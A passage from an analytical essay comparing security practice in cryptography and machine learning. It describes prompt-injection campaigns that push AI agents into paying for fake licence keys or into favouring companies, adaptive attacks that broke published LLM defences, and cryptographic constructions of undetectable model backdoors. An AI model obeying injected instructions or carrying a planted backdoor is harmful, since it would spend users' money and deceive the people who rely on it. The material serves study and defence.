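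Most of the real injections were not crimes. Some were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete the user's files, and most of those looked like experiments by individual website owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the figure doesn't show how common the attacks are. The archives also leave out most social media.

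Criminals have tried to make money this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a website posing as software documentation. The site's makers filled the page with search terms so that coding agents would find it. They also added off-screen text telling the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and provided a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. Ten linked code repositories led to similar sites.

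Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could make payments, using 26 different language models. The agent paid when running on four of them. The test involved no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. The result doesn't mean that 15% of agents in use would pay, since some models have far more users than others. The criminals' cryptocurrency address had received only payments larger than the page demanded, which may have come from earlier frauds. The page also offered the fake key to human programmers.

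The entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI incidents nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Its text is labeled "AI generated", and Zscaler's report documents no such loss. Anyone who counts entries in such databases to estimate how often agents are robbed will therefore count some attempts and demonstrations as thefts.

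Other reports support this but don't establish how much anyone lost. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites, whose aims included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Several sites shared the same templates, which suggests organised activity, according to OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were also developing tools for these attacks by August 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) describes a big rise in malicious toolsets found by the security firm ESET.

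Criminals can also make other people pay for their attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that a hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen access keys to AI services. The keys' owners are billed for the computing, which nearly eliminates one of the attacker's main costs.

### Advertisers, authors and propagandists

Many people who plant text for AI systems want a favourable answer rather than a payment. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to make AI assistants favour them. The companies were ordinary businesses. Typically, a company's website offered a button marked "Summarize with AI", which opened the visitor's assistant with an added instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Adding such an instruction costs almost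 nothing, so it can be worthwhile even if it hardly ever works.

Academics have also tried it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions, such as to give only a positive review, in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions. The instructions work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, and one author defended them as a trap for such reviewers.

Governments may want to influence the answers millions of people get from AI models. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that a pro-Russian network of websites known as Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and suspected that they were partly aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that about a third of the answers repeated them. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues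 tested four chatbots with a different set of questions and found false claims in 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between a third and 5%, because NewsGuard chose false claims that the network had spread. Neither test shows that propaganda changed a model's training, because chatbots that search the web can repeat an article they have just found.

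The profit model works best for the criminals Herley had in mind. It is of little use for understanding governments, which can run a network at a loss for years, or pranksters who only want amusement.

### Who pays when a defence fails

Defenders respond to incentives too. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings. In one of his examples, the burden of proof for disputed cash machine withdrawals fell on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, where proving the bank wrong was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

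Users of AI agents are often in the same position as the British customers. If an agent buys a worthless licence key, the user loses the money and may never notice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that asking users to confirm every payment would cost an agent's developer 2 million dollars in lost business and save users 10 million in fraud. A developer who compensates victims would gain 8 million overall by adding the step, while one who compensates nobody would lose 2 million.

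Competition might correct this if buyers could recognise a secure product. But Anderson and Tyler Moore observed, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for providing it. A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether an email assistant writes good replies, but it takes skill and extensive testing to find out whether it would resist a malicious email.

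Firms also benefit from releasing early. Anderson points out that software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first firm to attract many users may go on to dominate the market. Security checks slow that firm down and annoy the other companies whose products it wants to connect to. An assistant that connects to more accounts is also more attractive to users, but it gives an attacker more to steal.

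Developers bear some of the consequences. A public failure can drive customers away, and Google pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI products. But defence is ongoing work, because prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, as Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 organisations in the 2020 survey mentioned earlier were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

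### Is worst-case design worth the cost?

On his weblog, Simon Willison, a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". The attacker will look for the few attacks that still work, and a single success can expose a user's private data. But stopping 99% of the attacks that used to succeed is the same hundredfold cut that put the criminal out of business in the example at the start of this section.

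The disagreement is partly about the value of the target. If a success is worth a million dollars instead of 50, an attacker with the lowest success rate in the table still earns an average of 50 dollars per one-cent attempt. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains why such attacks have been fairly rare. An attacker who has to put effort into each victim needs victims of unusually high value and a way to identify them. AI agents may weaken this protection because they can cheaply read about each victim and write a suitable email. Google's researchers also expect automation to lower the cost of attacks.

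In the table, the 99% means that every attempt has the same small chance of success. But an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the assistant can find one email that gets through and send it to everyone, as the spam sender did. The 99% doesn't apply to that email. Herley's argument then holds only if such an email is expensive to find or soon stops working.

Worst-case design doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will want next year. Apruzzese and colleagues collected their evidence in 2022, when few language models could spend money or send email, so it was a poor guide to the risks of agents four years later. But nobody can yet build a language model that withstands every input, and a company that waited for one would have to do without language models. The economic argument is good enough for a program that recommends films, but it is much weaker for an agent with access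 to a company's bank account, where one successful attack could cost more than years of defence.

A designer can also make a successful attack less valuable instead of less likely, for example by limiting what an agent may spend. A Zscaler research director told SC Media he suspects criminals already keep their demands between one and five dollars to stay below such limits. A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred small ones, so the agent also needs a limit on its total spending.

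## How does each field find out whether a defence works?

A year without a known breach is weak evidence that a defence works, because perhaps nobody competent attacked it. Researchers in both fields therefore test defences by attacking them. Some cryptographic systems have survived decades of this, while most defences for machine learning models have failed as soon as a determined expert tried to break them. But cryptographers also had some bad surprises in 2022 and 2026.

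### The AES competition

In 1997 the standards agency NIST announced a competition for a new encryption standard. Cryptographers entered fifteen ciphers, each with a detailed description and working code. NIST passed these on to reviewers around the world and invited all cryptographers to "attack" the ciphers. After a first round of analysis, NIST kept five. In October 2000, after another round and comments from people in more than 40 countries, it chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, which became AES.

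Since nobody has proved AES secure, trust in it depends on failed attacks. Cryptographers learn from these failures by measuring how close each attack came. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers test attacks on versions with fewer. Attacks substantially faster than trying every key reach seven rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a seven-round attack, devised by an AI model, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It still needs the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages per second.

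### SIKE and HAWK

A scheme that has withstood attacks for a long time can still be broken suddenly. SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, had just reached the fourth round of NIST's search for *post-quantum cryptography*, schemes that would withstand a quantum computer. At the end of July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, with a program that recovers SIKE's secret keys.

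SIKE's designers meant its smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the program broke that version in less than an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. A later version of the program breaks the smallest version of SIKE in ten minutes.

A SIKE user picks a secret map from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the second curve along with the map's values at certain points. Castryck and Decru used those values and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the map. Cryptographers had studied the underlying scheme since 2011 but had found attacks only on altered versions of it.

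NIST had not yet adopted SIKE, so the competition worked as intended. The same is true of HAWK, a candidate for *digital signatures*, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher and a Claude model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cuts the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double its key length to regain the lost security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

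The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks HAWK now very likely won't become a standard. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), he writes that his biggest worry is that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. He adds that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Years of failed attacks are therefore weaker evidence of security if only a few dozen people were trying.

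### The weaknesses that AI systems found in late 2026

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which keeps the keys short. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, also found by a Claude model, that could solve some problems about such structured lattices much faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

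For lattices of a fixed rank (the number of structured blocks), the running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the size of each block. As an illustration, take a cost of exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$. Doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 then raises the attacker's work from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{81}$. If the work were $2^{n/2}$, it would rise from $2^{128}$ to $2^{256}$. A designer facing the new algorithm therefore gains much less from a larger $n$.

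The real algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation that this illustration leaves out. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they too are hopeless in practice. The standards also keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the speedup doesn't carry over to them directly. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

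In *Now It Can Be Told*, a post written hours before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more pessimistic. He wrote that if the result was correct, some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He also understood that the algorithm was impractical, so he and CIRG disagree less than it seems. He was describing the hardness assumption, which is now much weaker against quantum computers, while CIRG was describing the products, which nobody can break. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and can't say whether it will ever break the standardised schemes.

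In a more serious announcement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were present the whole time people relied on these systems. The companies said that the flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice results, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

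The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. That gives defenders time, but it prevents outside cryptographers from judging how bad the weaknesses are. They could do so with SIKE because anyone could run the program. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and to change after new discoveries. Her argument works best when the scrutiny is public. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each, since other people can use a failed attack as evidence only if they hear about it.

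Checking the attacks is becoming a bottleneck too. The HAWK attack comes with code that recovers a key from a weakened test version in a few hours, so anyone can verify it, but nobody can run the AES attack. Anthropic reports that the model found the AES attack in a week, and that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right.

### Defences for image classifiers

Machine learning researchers also publish their designs, but until about 2018 they mostly relied on each defence's inventors to test it. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences against adversarial examples that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly.

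All seven spoiled the gradients that attacks on images usually follow, without making the model robust. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. A brightness of 0.13 became 1100000000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack fails. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients from a smooth approximation of the encoding, and the attack worked again.

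This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences and broke all of them. By then, most of the inventors had tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but they typically stopped after one, which had failed for some incidental reason.

Inventors can catch some of these mistakes. In his 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini recommended letting the attack change an image without any limit. It could then replace a cat with a dog, so the model's accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failures aren't evidence that the defence works. The only kind of defence he listed as having held up was adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a model on attacked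 images.

### What counts as broken

In the same talk Carlini compared the success rates that different fields tolerate, crediting the idea to the computer scientist David Evans:

| Field | Attack success rate in a sound system | Rate at which the field calls it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ (1 in $3\times10^{38}$) | $2^{-127}$ |
| Computer systems | $2^{-32}$ (1 in 4 billion) | $2^{-20}$ (1 in a million) |
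| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ (1 in 2) | $2^{0}$ (every time) |

The table is partly a joke, and its first row is exaggerated. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues found a way to recover a full AES key almost four times faster than by trying every key, and people kept using AES. The rows also measure different things, since the cryptography figure is roughly an attacker's chance of guessing a random key, while the machine learning figure is closer to the share of test images that an attacker can make a model misclassify. Those images stay vulnerable no matter how many times the attacker tries.

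Still, the table shows a real difference in standards. Cryptographers will probably drop HAWK even though nobody can break it at full size, while in 2019 a classifier that failed on half of all attacked images could count as a good result. Carlini asked whether machine learning was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and concluded that "we are crypto pre-Shannon". Shannon had given cryptographers an exact definition of secrecy, but researchers on adversarial examples had only a distance between images, which they knew was a poor measure of how similar two images look to people.

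### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many slipped back into the earlier habits and tested new defences only on a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, which doesn't show whether a defence withstands new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adaptively attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

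They considered attackers with access to the model's weights, to its outputs and numerical scores, or to its outputs alone. They gave every attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results, kept the best candidates and revised them. In one version, a language model wrote the attacks and received further training on what had worked. They also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch an AI agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

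| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tried |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
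| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |
| A test hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The tests differ between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

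MELON shows how much a defence can depend on secrecy. It runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still takes the same actions, MELON attributes them to instructions in a document the agent read. When attackers knew about the second run, their success rate rose from 76% to 95%. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should expect this kind of loss when a defence relies on secrecy.

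The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of these, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had found better attacks than any person could. A program can't refine an attack on text through small, continuous changes, so ingenuity matters more, as it does in the rest of computer security. An inventor can't hire 500 people to test each defence, but a program's failure to break it is weak evidence that nobody else will.

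Combining several detectors didn't help much either. In cryptography, CIRG recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break every one. But language model detectors are all neural networks trained on similar examples, so a text that fools one has a good chance of fooling the next. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

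The main objection to these results is that the attackers had unusually good conditions. In the tests on detectors, the attacking program received the detector's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. A criminal sending emails to a stranger's assistant would not get that rating. But an attacker can often practise on a private copy of a defence, and several of these defences are public. The experiment supports the conclusion that the twelve original evaluations were misleading, but it doesn't show how often the defences would fail in ordinary use.

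Much of this record comes from a few researchers. Carlini worked on the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and Tramèr on the last two. Their choice of targets may have made the field look worse than it is, although a working attack is valid whoever found it. Cryptographers also break most of what they propose, including several candidates in the competition that produced ML-KEM. Unlike in machine learning, some proposals survive, and cryptographers wait years before relying on them.

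### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in a 2026 position paper that research on attacks and defences has made no real progress with language models, and that another decade may not change this. They think the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Defining "harmful" is not the only problem. If a user types out dangerous instructions and asks the model to repeat them, the model produces harmful text, but nobody learns anything from it. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases. The notion of a training example has also become vague. Removing one photograph's influence from a classifier has an exact meaning, because the result should match a classifier trained without it. But developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as the plot of *Harry Potter*, which a model can learn from reviews and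 encyclopedia articles even if the book was not in its training data.

The problems are harder to solve partly because attackers can do more. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Nobody counted this as an attack on image classifiers, since an attacker who retrains a classifier to make mistakes has only ruined their own copy. But an attacker who retrains a chatbot will accept some damage to its other abilities in order to get dangerous information from it.

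Machine learning defences are hard to evaluate partly because companies change their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats last month's attack may be testing a different system. The cipher AES has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. Machine learning researchers also use language models to judge whether answers are harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the answers the judge would mark as harmful, and the judge also misses the harmful answers that the filter lets through.

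Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the field only seems to be making little progress because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. This view has some merit, since Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that few real attackers need their changes to an image to be invisible. But researchers never solved that toy problem either, so it's hard to see why they should do better on a larger and vaguer one.

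Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while a classifier has to keep recognising guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless ones and combine the answers.

Some people would settle for layers of safeguards that make failure rare, with the details kept private. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but worry that outsiders can't rigorously test a system whose workings are hidden. They point to past cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security breaches. Another view is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues mostly agree, but say that robustness has improved in the average case and barely improved in the worst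 case.

### Do falling averages answer the complaint?

Image classifiers have improved on a test that gives some evidence about the worst case. The usual test runs a fixed set of strong automated attacks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, and counts how many photographs the model still gets right. The score is an average over photographs, but for each photograph it uses the most damaging change the attacks could find. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores about 44%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%.

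After seven years of work on tiny pictures and tiny changes, the defence still fails on about a quarter of the photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that scores would level off near 90% however large the models became. They showed people the altered photographs that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human scores would level off near 90% too, because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels.

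Success rates for prompt injection are usually averages over attempts, which makes them harder to interpret. An average of 5% could mean that each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, whatever task the assistant is performing. An attacker who tries a hundred times would then have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once on any task. The same average could also mean that attacks always succeed on one task in twenty and never on the others. Further attempts would then gain the attacker nothing, and the company could switch off the vulnerable task.

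Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how often attacks succeed on average and how much repeated attempts help. They tested agents on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in settings such as email and banking. The best automated attack took control of an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, in about 5% of attempts. Given four attempts, it succeeded at least once in 30% of cases. The two figures can't describe exactly the same attempts, because four chances of 5% add up to at most 20%. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same method succeeded in 45% of attempts.

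GPT-5 was therefore much harder to attack than the small model, and attacks developed on small open models didn't work on it. An attacker had to practise on GPT-5 itself, which costs money and gives OpenAI a chance to notice. A fall from 45% to 5% may be decisive against a criminal who needs cheap, repeatable attacks. It does little to protect a company with one valuable mailbox, because a patient attacker will make more than four attempts.

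A lower average attack success rate also doesn't rule out a better attack. The success rate against Spotlighting rose from 1% to above 95% when someone designed an attack for it, with no change to the defence. An evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. That is also true of AES, but cryptographers can add that the best practical line of attack reaches only seven of the ten rounds, and would take a million years even against those seven. A company that sells an AI agent could report something similar if it kept one version of the model available for testing and published the highest attack success rate anyone had achieved for each number of attempts.

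## What has cryptography proved to be impossible in machine learning?

Even if many defences fail, someone may still invent one that works. Ruling that out requires a proof, which can rest on a hardness assumption. For example, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that an efficient algorithm for learning certain simple rules would break RSA, so no such algorithm exists if RSA is hard to break.

Since 2018, theorists have used cryptography to prove impossibility results about adversarial examples, backdoors and filters for language models. Each result applies only to the exact problem stated in its theorem, and several can be circumvented.

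### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why every known classifier was vulnerable to adversarial examples. They gave four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

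Evidence suggests that a shortage of data does not explain why classifiers are vulnerable to small adversarial changes. With unlimited computing time, a learner could test every candidate classifier against the worst small change to each training example and keep the classifier that performs best. The number of examples this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data needed.

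One constructed task shows that computation can be the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. Each example is a point with many coordinates, and the two classes lie far apart along a few secret directions. But the average, the spread and many finer statistics of each class match those of an ordinary bell curve, so a learner who doesn't know the directions has great trouble finding them. One extra coordinate reveals the label through a tiny difference in its value. An ordinary learner can do well using that coordinate, but an adversary can erase the difference with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the secret directions.

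Bubeck and colleagues proved that any learner that works only with averages over the data needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier for their task. In spam filtering, for example, a query might return a slightly inaccurate figure for the share of spam that contains both "free" and "pills", but the learner would never see individual emails. Most learning algorithms fit this description, including the gradient methods that train neural networks. The proof needs no hardness assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that examine individual examples.

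In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues extended the result to every efficient learner by adding a hardness assumption. In the simplest version, a classifier must distinguish 1,000 coin flips from the output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches 500 random bits to 1,000. The generator has at most $2^{500}$ outputs among $2^{1000}$ possible strings, and fewer than one random string in two billion differs from any output by 100 bits or fewer. A classifier that checks whether a string is within 50 bits of an output will therefore almost always be right, even after an adversary changes up to 50 bits. But this classifier can't be run efficiently, because it would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which the hardness assumption rules out for efficient algorithms.

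A classifier is useful only if someone can run it, so the main version uses a generator built from the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs quickly, so a fast and robust classifier exists. A learner who sees only examples can't find it efficiently unless a standard assumption about such products is false. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy but leaves robust learning no better than guessing.

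These results don't show that recognising photographs is such a task. Ordinary photographs aren't constructed around a hard problem such as factoring, and people recognise what is in them fairly robustly. Image classifiers have also become much more robust since 2017, so poor methods caused at least part of the early failure.

### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

Computational hardness can also help the defender. Randomized smoothing protects even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could gain anything by defending only against efficient adversaries.

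In one example, every input comes with a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, so an adversary who alters the input needs a new signature. A valid one exists, which means the classifier has adversarial examples. An adversary with unlimited time could find them by trying every string, but an efficient adversary can't.

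Garg and colleagues present this as proof that such tasks exist, and leave open whether anything similar is possible for natural tasks such as classifying images. The signature also helps only if the adversary has to start from somebody else's input, because a spammer who writes an advertisement can sign it too.

### The bank's loan model

The best-known impossibility result concerns a dishonest supplier of models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the supplier has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The supplier can sell this service to applicants.

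The paper defines a backdoor as *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell the supplier's model from an honestly trained one. Let $h$ be the honest model, $\tilde h$ the supplier's model, and $A$ a testing program that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

must be negligible for every efficient $A$. The definition has a black-box version and a stronger white-box version, depending on the program's access to the model.

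A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing it in use doesn't help anyone copy it. Even an observer who chooses many applications and sees how the supplier would alter each one must be no better at producing a new altered application than someone who has seen no altered applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, a supplier can add a backdoor that is both non-replicable and black-box undetectable to the output of any training procedure. Their proof uses digital signatures. The supplier's model behaves exactly like an honestly trained model unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the supplier can produce. Anyone else who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. The backdoor is non-replicable because seeing signatures on some messages doesn't help anyone sign another.

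Undetectable backdoors also limit what tests can show about robustness. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples. A supplier could use it and add a backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. No efficient black-box test could tell this model from a robust one. Randomized smoothing doesn't contradict this result, because it replaces the model's answers instead of certifying the model as delivered.

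### What a buyer can see in the weights

A bank that reads the weights might notice the signature check. The white-box theorem rules out detection even when the bank can read the weights, but it applies to far fewer models. It covers random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights feeding that layer are random, and training only adjusts how the network combines the layer's outputs.

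The supplier follows this method faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. They appear to come from a bell curve but have a regular pattern along one secret direction, and moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the model's answer. An efficient program that noticed the pattern could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, even for quantum computers. (The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 concerns lattices with a special structure, while this theorem relies on lattices in general.)

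This backdoor is easy to copy because the supplier makes the same change to every application. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out what it was and use it on others.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more serious weakness in the 2022 proof, which shows that nobody can detect the key but doesn't show that an adversary needs it to find adversarial examples. An efficient adversary without the key can find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The bank's model would still be unsafe, but the supplier's key would be worth little.

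Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor whose key does give an advantage, for some networks with many layers. The key produces pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. The first layer must use fixed random weights to compress $n$ input numbers into $m$, and the later layers may stretch or shrink distances only within limits. The advantage of having the key grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can tell the backdoored model from an honest one only by a margin of about

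$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this margin is 0.1, so the best tester would be right about 55% of the time. Cryptographers wouldn't call that negligible. To lower the margin to 0.01, the layer would have to compress its input 10,000-fold.

Other extensions also have limits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes backdoors that are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models as a last step, scrambling them so that nobody can see how they work. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern image classifiers. None of these theorems covers a large language model trained in the usual way.

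### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Randomized smoothing isn't enough, because it relies on the model's answers for inputs close to the suspicious one, and a dishonest supplier can corrupt all of those answers. The paper instead uses *random self-reducibility*, an idea from the 1980s that replaces a question with several random ones. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a randomly scattered 15% of questions wrong. To compute 37 + 48, a user picks a random number, say 81. The user asks for 37 + 81 and gets 18, asks for 48 − 81 and gets 67, and then asks for 18 + 67 and gets 85, the right answer. About 61% of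 the time, all three replies are right. With a larger range of numbers, the user can repeat this many times and take the most common result, which is very unlikely to be wrong.

A similar method works for a model if the true answers follow a simple rule. Suppose an applicant's risk score depends linearly on the details of the application, so that each extra dollar of income changes the score by the same amount. The bank picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, at distances of 4 and 5 from it, and the model scores them 20 and 22. The score rises by 2 per step, so the suspicious application should score 12, even if the model gives it a different score. The bank repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. To change that median, the supplier would have to corrupt the model's scores on a large share of ordinary applications, and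 the bank would notice the loss of accuracy.

The method magnifies small errors in the model's scores. If the model had scored the nearer application 21 instead of 20, the estimate would have been 17 instead of 12. For the basic method and applications with 100 details, the theorem guarantees a given error in the result only if the model's usual error is 2,000 times smaller.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove versions for polynomials and for a class of rules that includes small decision trees. In every case, the security assumption is about the data, not the model, so a dishonest supplier can't violate it. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether loan defaults or photographs follow rules this simple. If they did, the bank could often train its own model, so it would have less need of a supplier in the cases where the remedy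 works best.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) changes the problem in another way, by having the defender judge only whether one particular input is a trigger, rather than the whole model. The backdoor changes almost none of the suspect model's answers to random inputs, so the defender trains a second model on those answers and checks whether the two models agree on the input in question. This works efficiently for any family of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under assumptions about obfuscation, no efficient defence works for programs in general.

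The positive result applies to an attacker who has to make a randomly chosen input into the trigger. Without this condition, an attacker could make the original and backdoored models look interchangeable, and no defence would be possible. But a real attacker would normally choose the trigger, so the result covers only part of the threat.

### Backdoors planted through training data

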